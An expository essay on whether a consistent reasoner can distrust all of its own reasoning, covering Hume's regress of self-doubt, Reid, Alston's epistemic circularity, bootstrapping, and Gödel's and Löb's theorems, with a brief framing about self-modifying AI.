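# Why a consistent reasoner cannot distrust all of its own reasoning, and what this means for self-trust in artificial agents

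## What it means to distrust one's own reasoning

Epistemic self-trust is a thinker's confidence in its own ability to reach true beliefs. Philosophers since Socrates have asked how much of this confidence a person can sensibly give up. In the twentieth century, logicians asked the related question of what a system of mathematical proof can establish about itself. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face both questions, because a program that can rewrite itself needs a way to judge whether the rewritten version will reason well.

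The central result concerns a thinker whose beliefs do not contradict one another, who knows what those beliefs are, and who forms them all by one set of mechanisms. Such a thinker cannot also believe that those mechanisms are mostly wrong. The philosopher Roy Sorensen gave an argument of this kind for outright beliefs in 1988. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can’t Believe I’m Stupid*, proved bounds on how mistaken a person can reasonably think she is about a given subject.

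The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* locates the difficulty of distrusting one's own judgement in having to use that same judgement to do so. A patient who concludes that a certain doctor gets most diagnoses wrong does not face this difficulty, because she is judging somebody else. The result is not obvious, since people know that they make mistakes and can list things they once believed and now know to be false. Enough evidence of error might therefore seem able to bring the patient to the same conclusion about herself.

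### A compass and the stars

Imagine a navigator who has sailed under thick cloud for days. Her only means of finding direction is a compass, so all her beliefs about the ship's heading come from it. A colleague on another ship has the same kind of compass and a clear night sky.

A navigator can check her compass against the stars. *Azimuths and Amplitudes*, a chapter of the American navigation manual known as Bowditch, describes the procedure. She takes the compass bearing of Polaris, looks up its true bearing for that hour and latitude in an almanac, and finds the difference. In the chapter's worked example, the compass bearing is 359.9° and the tabulated bearing is 359.2°, so the compass reads 0.7° too high and she can subtract 0.7° from later readings. The check works because the sky is, in the manual's words, her "only completely independent directional reference".

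*1492 A journal of Christopher Columbus' voyage* records that Columbus's pilots made such a check on 17 September 1492. They marked north by the star and found their compasses off by a full point (11¼°). The sailors were afraid. Columbus ordered a second sighting at dawn, and this time the compasses were correct. A disagreement between needle and star shows that something is wrong, but finding out what can take a second look.

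The navigator under a cloudy sky may suspect her compass, perhaps because she remembers that somebody stowed iron near it. She can stop steering by it, halt the ship and wait for the sky to clear. But she cannot correct the reading, because she would need to know how far it is from the true direction, and she has only the reading. Looking at the needle again will not help, and a second compass of the same make would help little. The manual calls for two types of compass that depend on different physical principles and so do not share their sources of error.

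A human navigator always has some beliefs that did not come from her compass, such as her memory of the iron and her knowledge of how iron affects compasses. For the analogy to fit the central claim, the compass must stand for every mechanism by which the thinker forms beliefs, including those that produced her suspicion.

### Belief, credence and proof

A belief is a relation between a thinker and a proposition, such as the proposition that the ship is heading north. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many philosophers and cognitive scientists identify beliefs by their causal role: evidence tends to produce and change them, and they guide what the thinker does. A belief-forming mechanism is any process that produces beliefs, such as perception, memory, deduction or a trained neural network.

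Logicians write "B p" for "the reasoner believes p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* distinguishes three attitudes a reasoner can take toward p. It can believe p (B p), disbelieve p by believing its negation (B not-p), or suspend judgement by doing neither. A set of beliefs is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, meaning that all the beliefs could be true together. This is a weak requirement, because the beliefs in a consistent set can also all be false.

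Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1, and "P(q)" stands for the reasoner's credence in q. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability:

- No credence is below 0.
- A proposition that is bound to be true has credence 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

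Someone with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain breaks the rules of probability, which require the two to add up to 1. She considers 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. She would therefore pay $1.20 for both tickets, which together are certain to pay exactly $1. Some epistemologists doubt that betting losses show anything about belief, and defend the same rules on grounds of accuracy instead.

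A reasoner who admits that she errs can have coherent credences and still have inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an author has credence 0.99 in each of the 300 sentences of her book. She should then expect three errors, and if the errors are independent of one another, her credence that there is at least one is about 0.95. These credences are coherent. The textbook chapter *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* translates between credences and beliefs using the Lockean thesis, which says that to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the author believes every sentence in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false, so her beliefs cannot all be true.

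Philosophers call this the preface paradox, and they disagree about how to respond to it. Littlejohn (2024) argues in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?* that it can be rational to believe a set of propositions that one knows to be inconsistent. If that is right, consistency is too strict a demand on outright belief, and the central claim is easier to defend when it is about credences. An author with coherent credences can admit to as many errors as those credences allow for.

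Self-knowledge here means having correct beliefs about what one believes and how strongly. A reasoner with perfect self-knowledge has B B p whenever it has B p, and when it does not believe p, it believes that it does not. Without self-knowledge, the other requirements rule out little. Someone who relies on her eyes may think "there is a cat in the distance, and I am severely near-sighted". Something is wrong with that thought, but its two halves do not contradict each other. Denying that rational thinkers must know their own beliefs would not do much to avoid the central claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt argues that this is because a person needs a good idea of what her beliefs are before she can usefully doubt them.

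The remaining assumption is that the reasoner is unified, meaning that it has one set of beliefs rather than several parts that hold different ones. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, explains the difference using Frank Ramsey's description of belief as a "map by which we steer". A unified reasoner steers by a single map, whereas people seem to use different maps on different occasions. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway tracks ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs are inconsistent together, but as Egan fills in the story, Lewis relied on a consistent set on each occasion, and he would have pointed one way for north on the street and another on the train.

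A fragmented thinker can easily distrust itself, because one part can reject the mechanisms that another part still uses. Egan imagines a student who leaves a philosophy class convinced that nobody should form beliefs by induction, and who then plays billiards relying on her ordinary expectations about the balls. Egan's earlier *Seeing and Believing* (2008) argues that some thinkers are better off fragmented, whatever their processing power, because fragmentation can keep the output of an error-prone mechanism away from the rest of what they believe. So the central claim applies to people only to the extent that they are unified, and Egan's evidence suggests that they are not very unified.

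The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them, where a mechanical procedure can decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger property, because a system can be free of contradictions and still prove false statements. One can treat such a system as a believer by reading B p as "the system proves p".

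Reasoners of this kind also cannot fully endorse their own reasoning. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system able to carry out a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem implies that such a system also cannot prove every statement of the form "if I prove p, then p".

### Three kinds of distrust

"Distrust" can mean three different things, and a navigator can do any of them to a compass without doing the others.

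A reasoner can distrust her own reasoning by thinking a particular output false. The navigator who sights Polaris and rejects the compass reading of 359.9° may still think the compass is a good one, since, according to the manual, hardly anyone can steer a ship to within a tenth of a degree anyway. The epistemologist John Pollock called evidence that counts directly against a conclusion a rebutting defeater. Distrust in this sense does not last long in a consistent reasoner, because she stops believing a conclusion once she thinks it false.

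A reasoner can think a mechanism unreliable without having a view about which of its outputs are wrong. Pollock calls evidence of such unreliability an undercutting defeater, because it undermines the link between a conclusion and the evidence for it. Suppose someone sees a cloth that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The cloth may still be red, but its look is no longer much of a reason to think so. The encyclopedia's entry on self-doubt gives an example about a person's own reasoning, taken from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor has just settled on a diagnosis of embolism when somebody points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. She has learned nothing new about the patient, but she ought to be less confident and check her work.

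Egan and Elga also distinguish an unreliable faculty, which tracks the truth poorly, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to give wrong answers. They hold that learning that a faculty is anti-reliable calls for a very different response from learning that it is merely unreliable. For example, a compass needle that swings at random is useless, but one that always points south when it should point north is as good as a sound one if the navigator knows this and reverses every reading. Once she does so, however, her beliefs come from the needle and the reversal together, and she does not think that combination is mostly wrong.

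Lastly, she can decline to rely on the compass. This is a decision, and it may not match her opinion of the compass. A cautious captain may leave an untested compass in its box without thinking it bad. In fog near rocks, she may steer by a compass she thinks is poor because there is nothing better on board. A thinker who declines to rely on a mechanism stops using it to form or keep beliefs.

The central claim is about a thinker that judges its reasoning mechanisms unreliable, meaning mostly wrong, but still relies on them.

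### Suspending belief and condemning its source

The claim that a consistent reasoner cannot distrust all of its own reasoning does not refute a thoroughgoing sceptic, who declines to rely on any of her faculties. Descartes set out to give up all his beliefs by doubting their sources, such as the senses, instead of examining each belief in turn. When he persuaded himself that he might be dreaming, he also stopped believing that he had hands. Socrates was more selective. He was confident that he did not know what virtue was, so he endorsed no particular answer, but he trusted his methods enough to keep looking. The encyclopedia's entry observes that in both cases the doubt was consistent with the remaining beliefs.

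The navigator under cloud can do the same. If she stops trusting the compass needle altogether, she can assign credence 1/32 to each of the 32 points on a traditional compass card as the ship's heading. She knows she is lost, but her credences are coherent and she is not being irrational.

A thorough sceptic cannot keep believing that her faculties are mostly wrong, since that belief came from the same faculties. She also has to suspend judgement about whether they are reliable. Descartes doubted his senses because he *might* be dreaming, without believing that he was.

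Suppose a navigator copies headings from the compass into her log with full confidence, but notes beside them that the compass is her only source for them and is mostly wrong. The claim rules out a reasoner like her, who keeps her beliefs while distrusting their source. Another sailor could accept her note about the compass and ignore the headings, but she can't ignore them because they are her own beliefs about where the ship is going. She can either become less sure of them or come to trust the compass more. To justify trusting it more, she would need evidence that it works, and on her ship any evidence about direction comes from the compass.

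## Checking the faculties with the faculties: Hume, Reid and their successors

In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes doubted his senses and then his reason, supposing that a powerful enough deceiver could make him go wrong even when he added two and three. He still used reason to rebuild his knowledge. He offered a proof that God exists and is no deceiver, and concluded that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes could trust the steps of this proof only because he perceived them clearly and distinctly. Descartes had used reason to restore his trust in reason, and a deceiver who could mislead him in arithmetic could also have misled him in the proof. Philosophers call this problem the Cartesian circle.

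### Correcting each judgement, then the correction

In "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume based his case for doubting reason on ordinary mistakes, without needing a deceiver. The rules of arithmetic may be infallible, but people make mistakes when they apply them. A mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time he checks it, and still more when his friends approve. Merchants rely on the layout of their accounts, as well as their accountant's skill, to guard against errors. Hume concluded that we should adjust our confidence in any conclusion for how often our reasoning has gone wrong before.

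Millican's *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (2018) gives an example in which this advice is useful. Someone has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if her answer is wrong. She checks her record and finds that she gets such equations right 95% of the time, so she should be willing to pay up to $50 to insure against a mistake.

Hume's second step was to point out that the 95% figure is itself a judgement made by the same fallible understanding. He argued that she is therefore rationally obliged to correct for the chance of error in that estimate, then for the chance of error in the correction, and so on without end. Even a favourable check is only probable, so each one lowers her original confidence. Hume concluded that the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

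Suppose each round of checking multiplies her confidence by 0.95. Her confidence is 0.95 after one round and 0.90 after two. After 13 rounds it is 0.51, and after 14 it is 0.49. It drops below 0.1 after 45 rounds and keeps falling towards zero.

Millican argues that zero on Hume's scale stands for indifference and −1 for certainty of falsehood, whereas zero on the usual scale of probability would mean that she is certain her answer is wrong. On this reading, a strength of belief *s* corresponds to a credence of (1 + *s*)/2. The 0.49 left after 14 rounds is then a credence of about 0.74, and the extinction of belief is a credence of 0.5.

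Hume could find no mistake in this argument, but he said that nobody had ever sincerely accepted its conclusion. He wrote that nature has "determin'd us to judge as well as to breathe and feel". After the first couple of corrections, the thinking becomes strained and further steps have little effect on what a person believes. He took this as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning, since belief that depended on reasoning alone would have destroyed itself.

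### Whether repeated doubt must destroy belief

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought the arithmetic was wrong. In a 1785 passage quoted by Millican, Reid says that a second judgement favourable to the first "must strengthen it". If the woman rechecks her records and finds that she has been right 97% of the time, she has no reason to become less sure of her answer. Reid also pointed out that infinitely many reductions can add up to a finite amount. If the successive doubts are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, her confidence settles at about 0.90. The Hume scholar Robert Fogelin defended Hume on this second point by assuming that the chance of error never falls below some fixed level. Millican finds that reasonable, because few people would feel close to certain when judging how well they estimate the reliability of their own estimates.

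The multiplication has a more basic fault, which remains even if the doubts never shrink. Let *x* be the probability that a claim is true, and *y* the probability that the judgement behind it is correct. Multiplying by 0.95 amounts to setting *x* = 0.95*y*, which counts only the cases where the judgement is correct. But a claim can be true even though the judgement behind it was faulty, as when two slips in a sum cancel out. Suppose that it has probability 0.5 in those cases. The laws of probability then require

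*x* = 0.95*y* + 0.5(1 − *y*)

and the same formula gives *y* in terms of the next judgement up. If the top judgement is certain, a chain of one step gives 0.95, two steps give 0.928, three give 0.917 and four give 0.913. Each correction is 45% of the size of the one before, and the credence settles at 10/11, or about 0.91. It settles at the same figure if the top judgement is certainly wrong, so the reasoner does not need a secure judgement at the top of the chain.

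Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson have developed this reply over several papers. *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (2011) takes up the objection that if every claim is merely probable, then so is the claim that it is probable, and nobody can work out the original probability. The paper traces this objection back to Hume. *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities* (2013) defends the consistency of an unending series of probabilities about probabilities. According to Millican, they read Hume's regress as one in which the effect of each further round of doubt dwindles. Millican doubts that Hume meant this, given how much weight Hume put on the argument.

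The reply depends on how likely a claim is to be true when the judgement behind it is faulty. The table varies this probability and keeps the 0.95 fixed.

| Probability that the claim is true if the judgement behind it is faulty | Credence at which the regress settles |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 |

Someone who makes a mistake in solving a quadratic equation will almost certainly get the wrong answer, so a figure near zero is reasonable for the first step. The figure can be higher at later steps, because if she was wrong to think that she solves 95% of these equations, she may still solve 80% of them. If the figure is 0 at the first step and 0.8 at every later one, her credence settles at about 0.89.

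A coherent reasoner can reach Hume's own result, but only in special cases. Suppose that a claim has probability 0.975 when the judgement behind it is correct and 0.025 when it is faulty, and that this holds at every level. Strength of belief on Hume's scale is then multiplied by 0.95 each round, and the credence settles at 0.5. This example assumes that, at every level, a faulty judgement is as good a sign of falsehood as a correct one is of truth. Being fallible is not enough reason for someone to assume this about her own judgement.

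The reply also takes the 0.95 and the 0.5 for granted. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that infinitely many such conditional probabilities might well justify a credence, but that this is compatible with foundationalism, the view that justification ultimately rests on beliefs that do not need support from other beliefs. A reasoner still needs some source for the conditional probabilities. So the calculation shows that someone who partly trusts her judgement can admit endless fallibility and keep her beliefs, but it does not help someone who does not trust her judgement at all.

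Millican's main objection is that reason does not oblige anyone to begin the regress. The woman with the equation has records of past equations, so it makes sense for her to estimate how often she gets them right. To check that estimate in the same way, she would need records of how accurate her past estimates of her reliability were. She probably has few of those, and she has none for the level above. Defenders of Hume such as William Morris reply that stopping at any level is arbitrary. Their position seems weaker, because running out of evidence is a good reason to stop. Hume may have come to agree, since the regress argument does not appear in his *Enquiry* of 1748.

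### Why trust reason more than the eyes?

Reid objected more generally to philosophers who reject the senses because of an argument. He said that reason and perception both come from God. If God could have given people faulty senses, he could have given them faulty reason too. A sceptic who trusts an argument against perception therefore favours reason over perception without grounds.

The point does not depend on Reid's theology, since someone who thinks that natural selection produced both faculties can also make it. But a common origin does not guarantee equal quality, just as one workshop can make both good and bad clocks. People also have evidence that some faculties do better than others at particular tasks, and most would rather count a large crowd than guess its size at a glance. Reid's argument works best against somebody who ranks the faculties before seeing evidence. It also does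 not rule out trusting neither. Reid and Hume were closer on this than their quarrel suggests. According to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, Reid criticised Hume's argument severely but agreed that reason cannot be defended by reason.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, took up Reid's question of whether it is rational to trust perception, memory, introspection, testimony and reasoning. He called a source reliable if it tends to produce mostly true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it. The obvious way to show that perception is reliable is to check its record. Someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there is one. Suppose we check many beliefs like this and 97% turn out to be true.

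To find out whether the goldfinch was there, however, someone has to look. A camera only postpones this, because someone has to look at the photograph. The argument that perception must be reliable because it lets people make successful predictions has the same problem, since people have to observe whether the predictions came true. Alston called this epistemic circularity. In an ordinary circular argument, the conclusion is among the premises. Here the premises don't state that perception is reliable, but anyone who accepts them is already relying on perception in practice. Alston called a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has this feature. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, deduction and induction are all basic, though he did not claim to have proved it.

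According to Alston, an argument of this kind can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing what she seems to see unless she has good reason to think otherwise. Then she can be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch without first showing that her eyesight is reliable. From many such beliefs, she can infer that her eyesight is reliable. Alston thought this could help someone in Descartes's position, who keeps relying on his faculties while wondering whether he has adequate reasons to. It cannot help someone who really does not trust her eyes, because she will not accept the premises.

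A person with strong evidence that her eyesight is bad does not meet the condition of having no good reason to think otherwise, so she cannot start collecting the premises. Alston's argument therefore allows self-trust to continue where it has not been challenged, but it does not show how to regain self-trust after evidence has gone against it.

Alston also conceded that nobody can justify everything at once. A person who insists on defending each premise, and then each premise of that defence, soon has to assume the reliability of the source she set out to defend. He compared this to tying down a belief with a rope. She can tie down any belief she likes, but not also the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on. In later work he tried to show, without appealing to beliefs that came from the sources people have, that it is rational in practice to keep using those sources. Lammenranta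 argues in *Circularity and Stability* that this attempt fails.

### Tests that every source would pass

If a source can support its own reliability, a bad source might be able to do so too. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated this problem with a driver called Roxanne, whose case Barnett also discusses. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, and counts this as a success. After repeating this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

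Epistemologists call this bootstrapping. Kallestrup explains in *Bootstrap and rollback* that Vogel and Stewart Cohen used it against reliabilists, who hold that a reliable process can give a person knowledge even if she does not already know that the process is reliable. If that is right, Roxanne knows each time that the tank is full. She can also see what the gauge reads, so she seems able to work out that it is accurate without checking it against anything else. Sosna (2021) observes in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification* that one could use a crystal ball to establish its own reliability in the same way.

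Probability theory explains the error. Suppose Roxanne starts with credence 0.5 that the gauge is reliable. Her procedure will record a perfect score whether the gauge is reliable or its needle is stuck. Since the result was certain either way, it is no evidence of reliability, and her credence should stay at 0.5.

The same objection applies to Alston's tally of goldfinches if the person who formed each belief checks it with the same glance. Alston can answer that the argument succeeds for perception and fails for the crystal ball because perception is in fact reliable and the crystal ball is not. But someone relying on perception and someone relying on the crystal ball go through the same steps, and neither can tell from those steps alone which source is reliable.

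Barnett instead holds that it is a mistake to rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. On this view, Roxanne goes wrong as soon as she believes that the tank is full. This fits her case well, since a driver with no reason to trust her gauge should not set off across a desert because it reads "full". The view is harder to apply to all of a person's faculties together. If they were all questionable, the person would not be entitled to rely on them for anything, including for reasons to stop questioning them.

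Testing a source by its own outputs is more informative when the source can fail the test. A person may remember leaving her keys in the kitchen and also remember taking them straight from the door to the bedroom. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. In each case she learns that something is wrong using only her own faculties. Passing such a test is some evidence in a source's favour, because the source could have failed. But it rules out only faults that would have caused disagreement, and some faults are consistent, as when a compass with iron beside it gives the same wrong reading every time.

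### When a faculty testifies against itself

Hume rejected a quick reply to arguments that use reason to attack reason. The reply is that a good argument of this kind would show that reason works after all, and a bad one can be ignored. Hume pictured reason as a ruler on a throne, whose enemy has to obtain "a patent under her hand and seal" before attacking her. The attack has only as much authority as it gets from reason. As it weakens reason, it also weakens itself, until neither has any authority left.

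Hume is right that the quick reply fails. If a mechanism produces the statement "this mechanism is mostly wrong", the statement could be an occasional mistake by a mechanism that is mostly right, or an occasional success by one that is mostly wrong. The statement therefore does not prove that the mechanism is reliable or that it is unreliable.

More extreme statements do lead to contradictions. A mechanism that is never wrong cannot produce the statement "this mechanism is sometimes wrong", because that would be a mistake. A mechanism that produces the statement "everything this mechanism produces is false" must also produce at least one truth, because if all its outputs were false, that statement would be true. This is a version of the puzzle about the Cretan who said that Cretans always lie. The contradictions depend on the words "never" and "everything", and they disappear when the statement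 is only about most of the outputs.

An outsider can even treat such a statement as evidence. Suppose she has credence 0.9 that a mechanism is reliable. She thinks there is a 5% chance that a reliable mechanism would output a statement that it is unreliable, and a 30% chance that an unreliable one would. If the mechanism outputs that statement, her credence should fall to 0.6. She can calculate this because she is using her own judgement, not relying on the mechanism.

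A thinker who has only the one mechanism is in a more awkward position. If she comes to believe that the mechanism is unreliable, she loses her reason for that belief. If she then drops the belief, her old reasons for trusting the mechanism return, and so does the argument against it. Hume described the sceptic's reasoning as strong and weak by turns. The thinker's position is unstable but not contradictory. Deriving a contradiction requires further assumptions, chiefly that she knows what she believes and keeps her beliefs while judging their source unreliable. The results of Sorensen and of Egan and Elga rest on these assumptions.

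### Beliefs that endorse their own source

A set of beliefs can be consistent and still imply that an unreliable process produced it. For example, a man might expect his life to go well and also believe that he expects this only because he inherited a gene for optimism. Both beliefs could be true, so they don't contradict each other. But by his own account, he would have been optimistic whatever his prospects were. His beliefs are therefore consistent but not self-ratifying, meaning that they don't imply that the process that produced them tends to produce true beliefs.

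Some writers on rationality hold that a reflective thinker's beliefs ought to be self-ratifying, and a few go further and argue that every claim about what is the case depends on a claim about what ought to be. Suppose a woman believes there is a plate on her desk and asks herself why. She answers that her eyes are working properly, which means holding them to the standard that they ought to show her what is there. If the belief also depends on her own careful thinking, she is holding herself to a standard too. Similarly, a mathematician cannot reasonably believe that she has checked a proof unless she was trying to read the notation correctly and follow each step.

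Critics reply that cats use their eyes to get around furniture without any view about what eyes are for, and that people believed there were plates in front of them long before anyone knew about the visual cortex. A computer program can derive theorems of arithmetic without accepting any standards. Defenders answer that the argument concerns only thinkers who ask where their beliefs come from, which cats and programs do not. That answer saves the argument but narrows it considerably, since people seldom ask where their beliefs come from either. The word "ought" may also matter less to the argument than it seems, because the woman could simply say that if her eyes are reliable then there is probably a plate, and that she thinks they are reliable.

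A more modest point survives these objections. Suppose a thinker has credence 0.5 in some claim and believes that it would seem true to her whether or not it was. She cannot coherently become certain of it on the grounds that it seems true, for the same reason that Roxanne cannot learn anything from her perfect score. This problem arises only for thinkers who have an unfavourable opinion about where their beliefs come from, not for those who have no opinion.

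The defenders also argue that if beliefs support the conclusion that they are untrustworthy, they cannot be trustworthy, because then that conclusion would be true. The argument works if "trustworthy" means free of all error, but if it means mostly right, the conclusion may be one of the few mistakes.

Self-ratification is not a sign of truth either. If someone believes that all her beliefs, including that one, came by divine revelation, then by her own beliefs their source is perfectly trustworthy. A theory can also change the standard by which it is judged. A psychologist who holds that people only respond to stimuli, and never reason about the world, seems to undermine her own book. She can answer that she wrote it by responding to stimuli, and that writing a good book has never involved anything more. Her critics will say that she has changed the meaning of the test.

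Self-endorsement can even be a bad sign in a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem such a system can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

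## Gödel, Löb and Smullyan, 1931 to 1986: why a consistent reasoner cannot vouch for itself

The mathematician David Hilbert hoped to prove that all of mathematics is free of contradictions, using only a weak theory that treats proofs as finite strings of symbols. In 1931 Kurt Gödel announced a result that ruled this out. A consistent system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A weaker system cannot prove the stronger system's consistency either, because the stronger system can prove everything the weaker one can.

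A system's proof of its own consistency should not reassure someone who doubts the system. In *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of his logic textbook, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition and multiplication. Its statements are about numbers, so Gödel gave every formula a code number. In one simple scheme, the symbol "0" has code 1 and the symbol "=" has code 2. The formula "0=0" has code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can have a code number too.

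A computer can check whether the number *m* codes a proof of the formula with code *n*, and PA can prove whichever answer is correct. Logicians write □A for the arithmetical statement "some number codes a proof of A", and read it as "A is provable". Proving that □A is false can be much harder, because it means ruling out infinitely many numbers.

The box satisfies three rules, called the derivability conditions. Hilbert and Paul Bernays set them out in a 1939 textbook, and Martin Löb later simplified them.

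- Necessitation: if the system proves A, then it proves □A. The proof of A has a code number, and the system can check that number.
- Distribution: the system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). In words, if "A implies B" and A are both provable, so is B. To get a proof of B, one joins the two proofs together and adds B as the last line.
- Introspection: the system proves □A → □□A. In words, if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. Here the system itself proves that it obeys necessitation, and the details for PA take about a dozen pages.

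Gödel also needed a sentence that refers to itself. Let F be any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express. Let *d*(*n*) be the code of the sentence made by putting the number *n* in place of the variable in the formula with code *n*. The formula "*d*(*x*) has property F" has a code of its own, which we can call *b*. Putting *b* in place of *x* gives the sentence "*d*(*b*) has property F". By definition, *d*(*b*) is the code of this sentence, so the sentence is true exactly when its own code has property F. Logicians call this result the diagonal lemma.

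If F is the property of not being provable, the lemma gives a sentence G that the system proves equivalent to ¬□G, where "¬" means "not". If the system proved G, it would also prove □G by necessitation and ¬□G by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G.

The second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside the system. Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as 0=1, so ¬□⊥ means that the system is consistent. The derivability conditions allow the system to prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, or "if this system is consistent, it does not prove G". If it could also prove ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and hence G, which a consistent system cannot do. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it meets these conditions and has a mechanically checkable set of axioms.

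The theorem gives no reason to doubt arithmetic. The mathematician André Weil joked that God exists because arithmetic is consistent, and the Devil exists because we cannot prove it. The logician Raymond Smullyan replied in *Forever Undecided* (1987) that people can prove that arithmetic is consistent, but not using only the axioms of arithmetic.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence G is one that the system proves equivalent to ¬□G. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that the system proves equivalent to □H is provable. Löb showed in 1955 that it is, as a special case of a general theorem: if a system proves □p → p, then it proves p.

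Löb's proof resembles a trick for proving that Santa Claus exists. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. This is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced "true" with "provable", which arithmetic can express, and added the assumption □p → p (if p is provable, then p).

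The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then p". The system then proves each line of the following table.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → p) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → p) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → p)) | necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → p) | distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □p) | distribution, from line 4 |
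| 6 | □S → □□S | introspection |
| 7 | □S → □p | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □p → p | the assumption |
| 9 | □S → p | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □S | necessitation, from line 10 |
| 12 | p | lines 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines establish that if S is provable, then p is provable. By assumption, if p is provable, then p. Together these give line 9, "if S is provable, then p". Line 9 is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S. It can then prove that S is provable, and p follows.

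Gödel's theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which p is a contradiction, ⊥. The statement that a system is consistent, ¬□⊥, is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, because denying a statement means saying that it implies a contradiction. So if a system proves its own consistency, it proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥.

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own soundness, as well as its consistency. The soundness schema for a system consists of all statements of the form "if this system proves p, then p". Anyone who trusts PA accepts all of them. But PA proves such a statement only when it already proves p, and then the statement is trivial, because a proven p follows from any condition. For example, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a true statement about colourings of finite sets that PA cannot prove, so PA also cannot prove that the statement would be true if PA proved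 it.

In a 1951 lecture, which Schwarz's chapter quotes, Gödel applied the point to mathematicians. Suppose a mathematician is certain that a set of axioms and rules is correct. She must then be equally certain that it is consistent. Since its consistency is a mathematical truth that cannot be proved within the system, she cannot also hold that the system contains all of mathematics.

### A consistent system that proves its own inconsistency

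Let PA\* be PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is PA\*. Otherwise the new axiom would lead to a contradiction, and PA could refute that axiom. PA would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

PA\* also proves that PA\* is inconsistent, since every proof in PA is a proof in PA\*. It can prove that an inconsistent system proves every statement, so it proves that PA\* proves 0=1. It also proves that 0 is not 1. It therefore proves "PA\* proves that 0=1, but 0 is not 1", which contradicts an instance of its own soundness schema.

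A consistent reasoner can therefore believe that its reasoning is unreliable in general, but this never becomes distrust of a particular proof. PA\* proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction. But no such proof exists, and for each specific number (0, 1, 2 and so on), PA\* also proves that the number does not code one.

If PA is consistent, the added axiom is false, so PA\* is unsound. The axiom still leads to no contradiction, because the axioms of PA do not describe only the natural numbers. They also hold in structures that contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra elements larger than all of these. In some such structures, an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of a contradiction". No actual list of formulas corresponds to that element, but PA cannot prove that no such element exists.

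Relying on PA\* would lead to mistakes. Suppose an engineer writes a program that searches the proofs of PA\* for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. PA\* proves that the program will stop, but in fact it will run forever.

PA\* lacks self-knowledge, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that a consistent reasoner cannot condemn all of its own reasoning. If we read "proves" as "believes", PA\* believes that it believes 0=1, but it does not believe 0=1.

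No consistent system of this kind can have complete self-knowledge. Such a system does not believe 0=1. If it knew everything it did not believe, it would know that it did not believe 0=1, and so it would believe in its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it would then be inconsistent. An argument that assumes self-knowledge therefore has to limit it to subjects, such as a ship's heading, on which the reasoner's beliefs do not refer to themselves.

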